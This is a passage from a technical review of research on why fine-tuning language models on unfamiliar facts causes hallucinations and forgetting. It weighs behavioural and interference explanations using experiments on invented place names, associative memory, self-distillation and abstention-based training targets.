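The behavioural account combines two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim is that fine-tuning teaches unhedged answering. The model still uses what it knows, but it states its most likely answer without qualification when it should express doubt or abstain. The stronger claim is that fine-tuning teaches ungrounded answering, so that the model stops using stored knowledge even where it has it. Kaplan and colleagues include both claims when they describe the account. They say that SFT first clones the behaviour of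 answering regardless of what the model knows, and that responses then drift away from prior knowledge as training continues.

In terms of the loss, unhedged answering is a rise in $u$ with no change in $c$. Such a rise can explain why a model stops refusing to write biographies of people it knows nothing about, but not why a model forgets facts. If a model gave "France" for Paris 99% of the time when it answered, answering more often should produce more correct answers. The model whose accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell sharply had answered every one of them, so the fall needs another explanation.

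Ungrounded answering could explain errors on facts the model still stores. In Schulman's picture, fine-tuning would teach a function that relies less on the knowledge graph. For Star Wars, looking up the stored fact produces the target, so training strengthens the lookup. For Benedict, the lookup produces Louisiana or New Mexico instead of the target, "Hubbard County", so training makes those answers less likely and strengthens whatever else in the network helps to produce the target. After thousands of such examples, the network might give less weight to stored knowledge on every question. It could then answer "Belgium" when asked about Paris, from a loose association between the question and European countries, even though it still stores the correct fact.

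### Why unknown facts would do extra harm

The main objection to this view is that fine-tuning on known facts also teaches a model to answer. The target answers are equally unhedged and push the model towards answering just as strongly. If learning to answer regardless of knowledge were the problem, it should not matter whether the facts were known.

A control by Kaplan and colleagues illustrates the objection. They trained one copy of Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and another on known facts only. Neither training set included any abstentions. They then tested both copies on known facts that were in neither training set. Final accuracy was 95.8% for the copy trained only on known facts and 78.0% for the copy trained on the mixture.

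The timing of the accuracy loss is also hard for this view to explain, because a model that already answers every question has little left to learn about answering. The copy trained on the mixture learned the question format in the first one or two epochs, when its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts, which matches the late onset that Gekhman and colleagues found.

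For unhedged answering, there is a fairly good reply if the model can tell known questions from unknown ones, because it can then have a different $u$ for each group. Training on known facts raises $u$ for known questions and affects unknown questions only through spillover. Training on unknown facts directly penalises abstention where abstention would have been right. The refusals that Becker and colleagues counted fit this, since they nearly disappeared when the training answers contained unknown claims.

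This reply covers abstention only. To explain the forgotten facts, a defender has to argue that only unknown examples can teach ungrounded answering, because the model can answer known ones from stored knowledge. Unknown examples continue to produce a large loss long after the model has learned to answer everything. Once the model reproduces the unknown answers, it must have found a way to produce them that its earlier knowledge did not provide, so the harm would appear as the model memorises those answers. The argument also explains why known examples of the same attribute gave some protection in the experiments by Dang and colleagues, since each one would have reinforced the use of stored knowledge.

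This is probably the best reply available, but it has a gap. Goldberg classed memorising as harmless and expected the harm to come from generalising. A general habit of guessing a plausible county would reduce the loss well before the model had memorised many individual answers, so the damage should appear early. Dang and colleagues did see early damage when the data contained no known examples of an attribute. But damage that appears only with memorising could just as well be a side effect of storing the new facts. To rule that out, a defender would have to show how the process that produces "Hubbard County" for Benedict comes to replace the lookup for Paris, and neither Gao nor Goldberg explains how this would happen.

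### What each version predicts

The two versions make different predictions about most of the quantities that researchers can measure.

| Observation | If SFT teaches unhedged answering | If SFT teaches ungrounded answering |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on unknown questions | Falls | Falls |
| Correct answers to known questions | Stay level, or rise if the model used to abstain | Fall |
| Timing of the harm | While the model learns to answer | While the model fits the unknown answers |
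| Training on known facts only | Some loss of abstention | Little or no harm |
| Training with "I don't know" as the target for unknown facts | Abstention survives | Known answers survive too |
| Old facts inside the network | Intact and in use | Intact but less used |

The last row can be tested directly. If SFT only changes how a model answers, a different prompt or a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from the network's activations) should still recover facts that the model no longer states. Recovering them would not prove that SFT only changes how the model answers, because interference might also block access to a fact without erasing it. Failing to recover them would be evidence against both versions, though a weak probe could also miss facts that the model still has.

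Kaplan and colleagues also predict that, if the model is learning a way of answering, unknown facts should do similar harm whether their subjects' names resemble real place names or are random strings of characters, as long as the questions and the type of answer stay the same. If the harm comes instead from storing new facts close to old ones, names that resemble real place names should do much more harm.

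## The view that new facts damage stored ones

When a neural network learns one task and then another, learning the second often makes it worse at the first. Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn in sequence, have tried many ways to limit this forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues treat the wrong answers that follow fine-tuning as another case of it. In their interference account, the model writes new facts into parameters that already hold old ones, and then gets some of the old ones wrong. Kaplan's co-authors include Zorik Gekhman, whose 2024 paper leaned towards the behavioural account.

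### The loss in three more models

Kaplan and colleagues drew their facts from four EntityQuestions relations: the country a place is in, its capital, the language of a work, and the country the work comes from. They trained on HighlyKnown and Unknown questions and tested on held-out HighlyKnown ones, so any drop in accuracy came from forgotten facts.

In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, the fall of about 15 points from the 93% peak levelled off once the model had learned nearly all the unknown facts. The larger Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B lost somewhat less. They ended at 85% to 86%, 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

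Facts that the models knew less firmly were more fragile. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43% in the smallest model and by 18 to 19 points in the other two. This makes sense if new facts disturb old ones and only a firmly stored fact can absorb the disturbance. (Gekhman and colleagues' run on Unknown examples alone points the other way, since accuracy there fell less than half as much on MaybeKnown questions as on HighlyKnown ones.)

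None of this distinguishes interference from ungrounded answering. To separate the two, Kaplan and colleagues had to change the facts while keeping what fine-tuning taught the model about answering the same.

### Bergadena and the random identifiers

The researchers invented two sets of places, assigned each place a real country at random, and taught the model which country each was in, always wording the question the same way. For the first set, they broke real place names into tokens and recombined them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena", and discarded any result that matched a real place. For the second, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The behavioural account predicts similar harm from both sets.

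The name-like places lowered the model's score on real places by several points even in the smaller sets, and by 39 points in the set of a million. The identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size up to a million. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases, so the smaller drop with identifiers was not due to a failure to learn them.

This also counts against the idea that the network runs out of room and drops old facts to store new ones. A million facts about identifiers presumably take up at least as much room as a million facts about name-like places, yet they did almost no harm.

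Changing the answers made little difference. In runs with a million facts, name-like places lowered the score by 38 points when their countries were real, 38 when the countries had invented names, and 41 when the countries were random labels. The identifiers lowered it by 4 points each time.

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of name. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. These representations are vectors, or long lists of numbers, and they were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

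| Kind of invented place | Similarity to real cities (last layer) | Loss on known places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. The similarity existed before fine-tuning, so someone could have predicted the order of the losses from the base model alone. This is good evidence that the harm depends on how closely new subjects resemble old ones.

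The design may exaggerate the damage, though, because it assigns invented place names to countries at random. A real place name often hints at its country, as "-burg" hints at Germany. Bergadena sounds Italian or Spanish, but the random draw may put it in Greece. Thousands of such pairs teach the model that a place's name is no guide to its country, which could hurt its answers about real places wherever it relied partly on such hints. Identifiers contain no such hints. Ordinary unknown facts, such as the location of Benedict, preserve the usual link between names and countries, so they may do less damage than the invented names.

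### How Bergadena moves Milan

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues use an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of storage that dates from the 1970s. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer $y$ has its own direction $u_y$, and the score of an answer is higher the further the network's output points in that direction. The memory stores a fact by adding the product of an answer direction and a key to a matrix $W$. All the facts share this one matrix:

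$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, such as Italy for Milan. To answer a question about $x$, the memory multiplies the matrix by the key and scores every candidate:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. In practice the keys overlap, so a question about Milan also retrieves a little of what the memory holds about similar subjects. Each key would retrieve only its own fact if all the keys were at right angles to one another.

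Now suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece. The gradient of the SFT loss gives the change that one training step makes to the matrix:

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\bar u$ is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The step therefore adds Greece, subtracts what the model expected, and attaches the difference to Bergadena's key. Multiplying this change by Milan's key shows how much the score of an answer $y$ changes for Milan:

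$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which equals the cosine similarity when both vectors have length 1. With keys of length 1, the first factor is the change in the score for Bergadena. The score for Milan changes by that amount multiplied by the overlap between the two keys.

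Suppose, using invented scores, that Italy leads Greece by 1.2 for Milan, and that training on Bergadena has raised Greece by 2 relative to Italy for Bergadena. With an overlap of 0.71, as for the name-like places, Milan's scores shift by 1.42 towards Greece, and the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.45, as for the identifiers, the shift is 0.9, so the model still puts Milan in Italy.

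In the experiments, thousands of places push Milan towards many different countries, and these pushes only partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues estimate what remains from $S$, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and all the new keys:

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the lead of the correct answer for Milan over the next best answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting is more likely with more new facts, larger overlaps or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the correct answer had a large lead. The effect of the lead is consistent with the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts.

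The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning and that no two new facts share an answer with each other or with the old fact. The experiments break both assumptions, the second because a million places share a limited list of countries. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their answers repeat, and claim only that the model predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting occurs.

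The formula gets even the order wrong when one uses the measured similarities to compare sets of different sizes. A million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an $S$ of at least 200,000. Ten thousand invented names can't give more than 10,000, because no squared overlap exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but the model lost about 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the names.

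This result probably doesn't refute the account. Much of the 0.45 similarity may come from a component that all the representations share, and the changes training makes through a shared component largely cancel when the training data spread the places evenly over countries, as they did here. The overlap that matters would then be much smaller for identifiers than the raw similarity suggests, but someone would have to measure it.

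### Protecting the old answers

Language models of this kind alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research links the feed-forward layers in particular to stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained one type of layer at a time and froze the rest. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen 2.5-1.5B then answered correctly.

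| Layers trained | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

With attention-only training, the model learned to answer in the right format, learned almost none of the unknown facts, and forgot very little. Its training data still contained 8,000 flat answers to questions that it couldn't answer, so training on such answers is not enough to cause forgetting. The model apparently has to store them. Training only parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. When the model learned 24% of the unknown facts, for example, accuracy on the held-out ones was 88.3%. (A remark in the paper's appendix that training the whole attention block fails to protect old facts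 contradicts the paper's own figures.)

Attention-only training does not help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts, so for that case the researchers used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch to teach it the question format, and kept a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then trained the model on the full mixture, adding a loss term that grows as the model's next-token probabilities diverge from the teacher's.

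This reduced the drop in accuracy on held-out facts to about 2 points from the peak. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. Four methods that limit changes in the parameters, rather than in the output probabilities, worked much less well, leaving accuracy on held-out facts between 80.4% and 83.4% even at their best settings.

Kaplan and colleagues use the associative memory to explain the difference between the two penalties. Interference causes forgetting by shifting the scores of answers, and a penalty on changes to the output directly opposes those shifts. A general penalty on parameter changes applies regardless of which old facts a change will affect. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, constraining only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3. The same constraint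 on 76 random tokens made no difference.

The researchers also measured how far the representations of known places moved from their starting point in a middle layer of the network, using one minus cosine similarity. In every condition they moved by about 5% in the first epoch, while the model learned the format. This rose to about 11% when the model trained on name-like places without self-distillation, the only condition with heavy forgetting. It stayed near 5% when the model trained on identifiers, or on name-like places with self-distillation. The known and invented places moved apart, so the representation of Milan did not simply move towards that of Bergadena.

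Self-distillation is weaker evidence for interference than it seems, because it also changes how certain the model learns to be about the new facts. If the two terms in the loss have equal weight and the probabilities are compared without adjustment, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and those of ordinary SFT, which put 100% on the target answer. If the teacher gives Greece a probability of 2% for Bergadena, the loss is lowest when the model gives it 51%. Greece is still the model's top answer, so the fact counts as learned in the test. (Kaplan and colleagues sharpened the probabilities before comparing them, which changes the exact figure.) A defender of the behavioural account could therefore reply that the model forgets less because it is no longer trained to be certain about things it doesn't know.

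Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, training on 15,000 examples for five epochs. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. With a larger language model as the judge, the base model's responses beat reference answers 38.8% of the time. The rate was 50.5% after ordinary SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training.

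That is encouraging for developers, but the test had only 229 questions. Under ordinary SFT, the model ended with 17 fewer correct answers than at its peak and six fewer than at the start. The researchers also didn't remove the unknown facts from Alpaca and train again, so the result doesn't show that those facts caused the decline.

### Invented people

Zucchet and colleagues had reached a similar explanation a year earlier in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained a small model, with 44 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Its recall of the first group collapsed within a few hundred steps, and the collapse was worse with more new people. Fine-tuning on people who had rarely appeared in pretraining caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

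The researchers first suspected the attention layers, but the attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning. They then trained a much simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, to link 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible answers. When they added new pairs, the network got worse at the old ones in much the same way. This network processes no language and has no way to abstain, so it can't have copied anyone's habit of answering questions. Storing new associations is evidently enough to damage old ones, at least in a small network.

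The timing differs from what Kaplan and colleagues saw. In the biography model, recall of old facts collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people, whereas in Qwen it declined as the model learned the new facts. One possible explanation, based on the associative memory, is that a training step is largest when the model is confidently wrong, and the biography model began fine-tuning with confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. The known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' training data may also have limited the early damage.

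Those confident wrong predictions are fabricated answers that the model produced without any fine-tuning. They appeared during pretraining, as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals. For an unfamiliar person, the best prediction gives each birthplace or employer a probability that matches how common it is. The model did worse because it assigned too much probability to particular wrong answers. On average, though, it was less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned about, with a lower probability for its top answer and more spread-out probabilities overall. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are detectable to some extent.

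### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues (2026) attribute the damage to a change in attention. They measured how much attention weight the model puts on a person's name when it produces the first token of the answer. As the share of unknown people in the training data rose, both this weight and accuracy fell. A model that puts less weight on the name relies more on the other words in the question, which is consistent with their finding that the damage spreads to similarly worded questions.

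To test whether the shift causes the errors, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. This substantially reduced the loss on the affected attribute and on real questions from EntityQuestions. But on the real questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, so attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

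The lower attention to names that Dang and colleagues found is also hard to reconcile with the stable attention in the biography model. The two studies used different tasks, since Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on biographies in the same form as the pretraining text and Dang and colleagues fine-tuned on questions. The freezing experiments suggest a way to reconcile the findings. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training everything, so the damage doesn't require any change to the attention parameters. Frozen attention layers can still distribute attention differently when their inputs change, so damage elsewhere could have caused the lower attention to names.

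Two other results from Dang and colleagues fit the interference account less well. Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by about 52% after one epoch and 49% after 20, although the model had learned only about half of the unknown facts by the third epoch. If storing new facts causes the damage, the damage should grow as the model stores more of them. The early training steps may cause most of the harm, as in the biography model, but that would leave the contrast with Qwen's gradual decline unexplained.

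The second result is that learning the birth years of unknown people hardly affected the model's answers about where known people had studied. The unknown people had the same kind of name whichever attribute the researchers taught, so overlap between names can't explain this by itself. The key would have to represent the attribute as well as the person, or else the known examples of the other attributes protected the model's answers about those attributes.

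A larger model was no safer. After one epoch, the loss on the affected attribute averaged 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B.

### What a behavioural account can still explain

Kaplan and colleagues call the gap between names and identifiers difficult to reconcile with a purely behavioural account. But they scored only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. They didn't ask about other places it didn't know or count refusals. A model that has learned a million identifiers may still place Milan in Italy but also name a country for any made-up place without hedging. The experiment is therefore relevant to ungrounded answering but not to unhedged answering. Interference also doesn't obviously explain why the models that Becker and colleagues trained on unknown claims almost stopped refusing to write biographies.

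Ungrounded answering could still be the explanation. Because the identifiers look so odd, the model could learn to answer without recalling anything when it sees one, but still use its stored knowledge for ordinary names. It would then learn the same policy from both sets, but apply it to Milan only after training on names that look like Milan.

The graded experiment doesn't rule out a habit triggered by how much a string resembles a city. Kaplan and colleagues trained a probe on the base model's representations to tell cities from other things. It gave identifiers an average probability of 0.29 of being a city, compared with 0.50 and 0.62 for the intermediate kinds and 0.71 for the full invented names. Such a habit would therefore spread to real cities in the same order that interference predicts. A clean test would need names that the model treats as places but represents differently from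 real places, and such names may be impossible to make.

Still, a habit that the model acquires only by memorising, and that spreads only to similar subjects, is no longer a general policy of answering regardless of knowledge. It is close to interference, and differs only in whether the model still stores the old fact intact when it answers wrongly.

One of Kaplan and colleagues' results looks like a change in how the model answers. Training on known facts alone cut accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown questions from about 15% to 4–5%, while training on the mixture of known and unknown facts left it at about 14%. The known-only data contained no new facts that could interfere with stored ones. The researchers suggest that training on firmly stored facts reinforces a way of retrieving facts that works poorly for weakly stored ones.

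### Whether the model believes that Milan is in Greece

Kaplan and colleagues use Milan as an illustration. They don't report which wrong answers their models gave, so it isn't clear how often the models assigned a forgotten place to the country of a similar invented one. But suppose a fine-tuned model does answer "Greece" when asked where Milan is.

If the model now has a false belief that Milan is in Greece, it should also put Milan there when the question is worded differently, and perhaps say that people there speak Greek. If it has only failed to recall where Milan is, it may get those questions right. Kaplan and colleagues tested each fact with one form of question, so their results can't distinguish a false belief from failed recall. They allow that recall may have failed, which fits other evidence that models store facts they don't express.

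In the associative memory, the old link between Milan and Italy is still one of the terms that add up to $W$. Fine-tuning adds other terms that outweigh it, and removing them would restore the answer "Italy". While they remain, every question that uses the same key and matrix gets the answer "Greece", so it is hard to see in what sense this memory would still believe that Milan is in Italy. A real network may have several ways to retrieve a fact, and fine-tuning may damage only some of them.

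There is decent evidence that the failure is often one of recall. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown people and then on questions about known people, which made up the last fifth of the training data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and it was higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. The people in the test never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the last examples can't have taught the model the answers again. Accuracy also recovered on an attribute that those examples left out. Zucchet and colleagues likewise saw performance on previously learned people partly recover in some runs without any repetition of their biographies.

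Many of the forgotten facts must therefore still have been in the network when the model got them wrong. This makes "Milan is in Greece" look more like a failure to retrieve "Italy" than a sign that the model had firmly learned the wrong country. Still, a fact that the model can recover only after more training is of little use when it answers.

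## Whether changing the target answers changes what the model asserts

If fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond when it lacks an answer, then keeping the questions and changing the target answers should teach it a different response. This prediction doesn't follow from the interference account for facts the model never knew, because there is no old fact to damage. Several groups have tested it, some by training the model to say "I don't know" and others by deleting unfamiliar claims from longer answers.

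### A default for unfamiliar questions

Before a model has memorised the answers to unfamiliar questions, it can lower its loss on them by learning what such answers usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result an intelligent "blind guess". It is the one distribution over answers, the same for every question, that has the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

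$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer of example $i$. The sum is lowest when $P$ gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those targets. If a fifth of the unfamiliar location questions had the target "Texas", the blind guess would give Texas a probability of 20%. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess whenever a test question was also unfamiliar.

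The test of this prediction used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model, when prompted with a few example questions, gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the training examples were familiar and half unfamiliar. In one version of the data, all four letters were equally common as targets. In the other, the unfamiliar examples had only B and C as targets, in equal numbers.

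On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread targets approached 25% for each letter. The other model approached 50% each for B and C, whichever letter was right. The training sets differed only in the targets of the unfamiliar examples, so those targets must have caused the difference.

The researchers then used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. In one training set, they kept all the correct answers. In another, they made "I don't know" the target for every unfamiliar question. In a control set, they used the same number of "I don't know" targets but assigned them without regard to familiarity.

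When every training target was the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model instead abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. The control model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, as expected if a model learns to abstain at the rate its demonstrators do.

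So a model learns to abstain on the right questions only if the "I don't know" answers in its training data match the gaps in its own knowledge. When they did, the model also abstained appropriately on new questions, so it must have had some internal indication of which ones were unfamiliar.

This is good evidence that SFT can teach unhedged answering, although it also suggests that "answering regardless of knowledge" is a poor description of the learned policy. In both versions, the MMLU models responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the targets determined how they responded to unfamiliar ones. The experiments provide less evidence about forgotten facts, since the models still answered most familiar questions correctly. Every training set contained unfamiliar questions, so the results don't show whether a model trained only on familiar ones would have fabricated fewer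 answers.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained with rewards instead of target answers. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing could never score lower than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering scored higher on average than abstaining only when the answer had more than a 60% chance of being right, and the model learned to abstain.

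They also trained reward models, which grade responses so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. The correct grade was 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and the familiar training examples were half true and half false. When the unfamiliar training examples were all true, the reward model's grades for unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1, even for false answers, and when they were all false, the grades drifted towards 0.

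Reinforcement learning with a reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims would train a model to fabricate. Kang and colleagues therefore compared a reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with one trained on samples from Llama 2 7B itself. Llama's answers on unfamiliar topics are mostly wrong, so most of them have low grades. After reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-based reward model, 53% of the facts in a model's biographies were true, compared with 64% with the Llama-based one. For plot summaries, the figures were 54% and 80%. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 47% for biographies and 45% for plot summaries.

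The reward-model result suggests that the default has little to do with question answering itself. When a model doesn't recognise an input, its output seems to drift towards the outputs that training paired with unfamiliar inputs.

### "I don't know" as the target

Gekhman and colleagues took the training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the base model, replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know", and trained again. At early stopping, accuracy on the questions that the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions. The table converts their results into percentages of all test questions.

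| Targets for unknown facts | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answers | Convergence | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At early stopping, the new targets reduced the model's right answers by 6.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 34.6. Had it abstained on a random 41.3% of the questions, its right answers would have fallen by almost 18 percentage points, so its abstentions were fairly selective. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention none, the model trained to abstain scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of a point.

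The new targets also prevented most of the late decline in correct answers. Between early stopping and convergence, the share of questions answered correctly fell by 4.2 points for the model trained on correct answers and by 1.9 points for the model trained to abstain. The abstaining model's accuracy on the questions it answered did not change.

The interference account predicts this protection just as well as the idea that the model learned a better habit, because replacing "Hubbard County" with "I don't know" also removes a fact that the network would otherwise have to store. Deleting the unknown examples had protected the model too. But interference doesn't predict that the model abstains on new questions, and mostly on ones that it would have got wrong.

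Gekhman and colleagues took the idea from earlier work, including *R-Tuning* (2023), which sorts training questions by whether the model can already answer them and then trains the model to decline the ones it can't. *R-Tuning* reports that the ability to decline carries over to other tasks and improves with training on several tasks at once, and calls refusal a "meta-skill".

### Removing single claims

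Long answers usually mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so a blanket "I don't know" is a crude target for them. *FLAME* instead has the base model write the training answers to questions that need factual knowledge, on the assumption that it will mostly write what it knows. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts with the human answer and estimates the probability the base model assigns to each claim in context. One version of the method, UNIT-cut, deletes the improbable claims. Another, UNIT, keeps the whole answer and trains the model to add a statement of what it is unsure about. UNIT made no statistically significant difference to the truthfulness or helpfulness of the answers compared with ordinary SFT, as one might expect if it changes only the hedging.

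Becker and colleagues proposed Recall Rewrite, which uses their test of whether the base model can answer several questions about a claim. A second model deletes every claim that fails the test and otherwise preserves the wording. If too little is left to answer the request, it writes a refusal instead.

One training answer, for example, included the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore deleted the claim and kept the rest of the answer. In another example, the user quotes a lyric from the Beatles song "Dear Prudence" and asks what it is from. The base model attributed the lyric to "Beautiful Day" by U2 all ten times, so Recall Rewrite replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

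Most of the edits were small, and the typical rewritten answer kept 97% of its characters. The procedure removed 8,199 of 64,301 claims and introduced 302 refusals.

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each version of the data and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. They also tested Evidence Rewrite, a variant of FLAME that checks the base model's answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims. The numbers of unsupported claims in the table are estimates, calculated from the number of supported claims and their share of all claims.

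| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

UNIT-cut gives the clearest evidence that changing the target answers changes what a model asserts. It reduced the number of false claims by about a third, while the number of true claims barely changed and the model refused no more often than before. The model apparently learned to leave out details it was likely to get wrong.

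FLAME's failure is also informative. Its targets contain nothing that the base model couldn't have written, so one might expect them to be safe. However, a base model asked about Benedict may write "Louisiana", and FLAME would then train it to state that guess as a fact. Evidence Rewrite did better by filtering out such guesses. (*FLAME* itself reported more factual answers, but from a full procedure that also included preference training.)

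Recall Rewrite produced the highest share of supported claims, partly because its model declined half of the requests. Of the claims made by the model trained on the original answers, 36.0% were true across all subjects, but 48.5% were true for the 248 people whom both models wrote about (14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography). For the same people, 56% of the Recall Rewrite model's claims were true (10.3 true and 8.0 false per biography). So about 12 points of its 20-point gain came from declining the harder subjects, and about 8 came from writing more accurately about the others.

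How often the model refuses depends heavily on how many refusals are in its training data. Becker and colleagues ran a version of Recall Rewrite with the same rule for removing claims but only 100 refusals in the data. The resulting model declined to write 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's share.

### The same refusals with different answers

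When the share of known claims in the training answers fell from 100% to 50% to 0%, the number of biographies that Becker and colleagues' models declined fell from 214 to 13 to 4. The number of refusals in the training data can't explain this drop, because all three training sets contained the same 302 refusals.

The models also differed on UnknownBench, a test that pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about concepts that don't exist. On two of its three parts, the models trained with 50% or 0% known claims declined about as many unanswerable questions as a model trained on the original data. They also declined answerable questions more often relative to their correct refusals. The model trained only on known claims had the best balance between declining unanswerable questions and answering answerable ones on all three parts.

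The paper's main score exaggerates the differences between the models because it counts every refusal as fully correct. It averages the share of supported claims over all requests, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. On the biographies, the three models scored 69.9%, 38.7% and 38.4%. Without refusals, their scores are roughly 47%, 37% and 38%, calculated from the published figures. This reduces the advantage of training on known claims from 31 points to about 10, and part of that remaining advantage comes from the model declining harder subjects. Becker and colleagues describe the gain from Recall Rewrite as a more conservative way of responding, not better writing at equal coverage.

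The study did not control the length of the training answers, which were shorter in the versions with more unknown claims. If models imitate length, and longer answers contain more errors, the shorter answers should have made the models trained on unknown claims more accurate. The biographies also differed too little in length to explain the gap in accuracy, with about 18 checkable claims each after training on known claims and 19 after training on unknown ones.

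The results at 50% and 0% known claims were probably similar because the researchers applied the ratio within each answer. Most factual answers in the half-known set must therefore have contained at least one unknown claim. If a model learns whether to respond at all from whether it could have written the answers it sees, this set would have nearly the same effect as one with no known claims. Mixing wholly known answers with wholly unknown ones might produce a more gradual change, closer to the straight line in short-answer experiments.

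The refusals worked surprisingly well, given that they were only loosely related to what the model knew. The base model knew 60.9% of the claims requiring knowledge in the answers that Recall Rewrite turned into refusals, compared with 81.7% in the answers it kept. Seven refusals replaced answers from which no claim had been removed. The experiment used only one model and one dataset, so the collapse in refusals is more reliable than the exact figures.

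### Teaching the facts first

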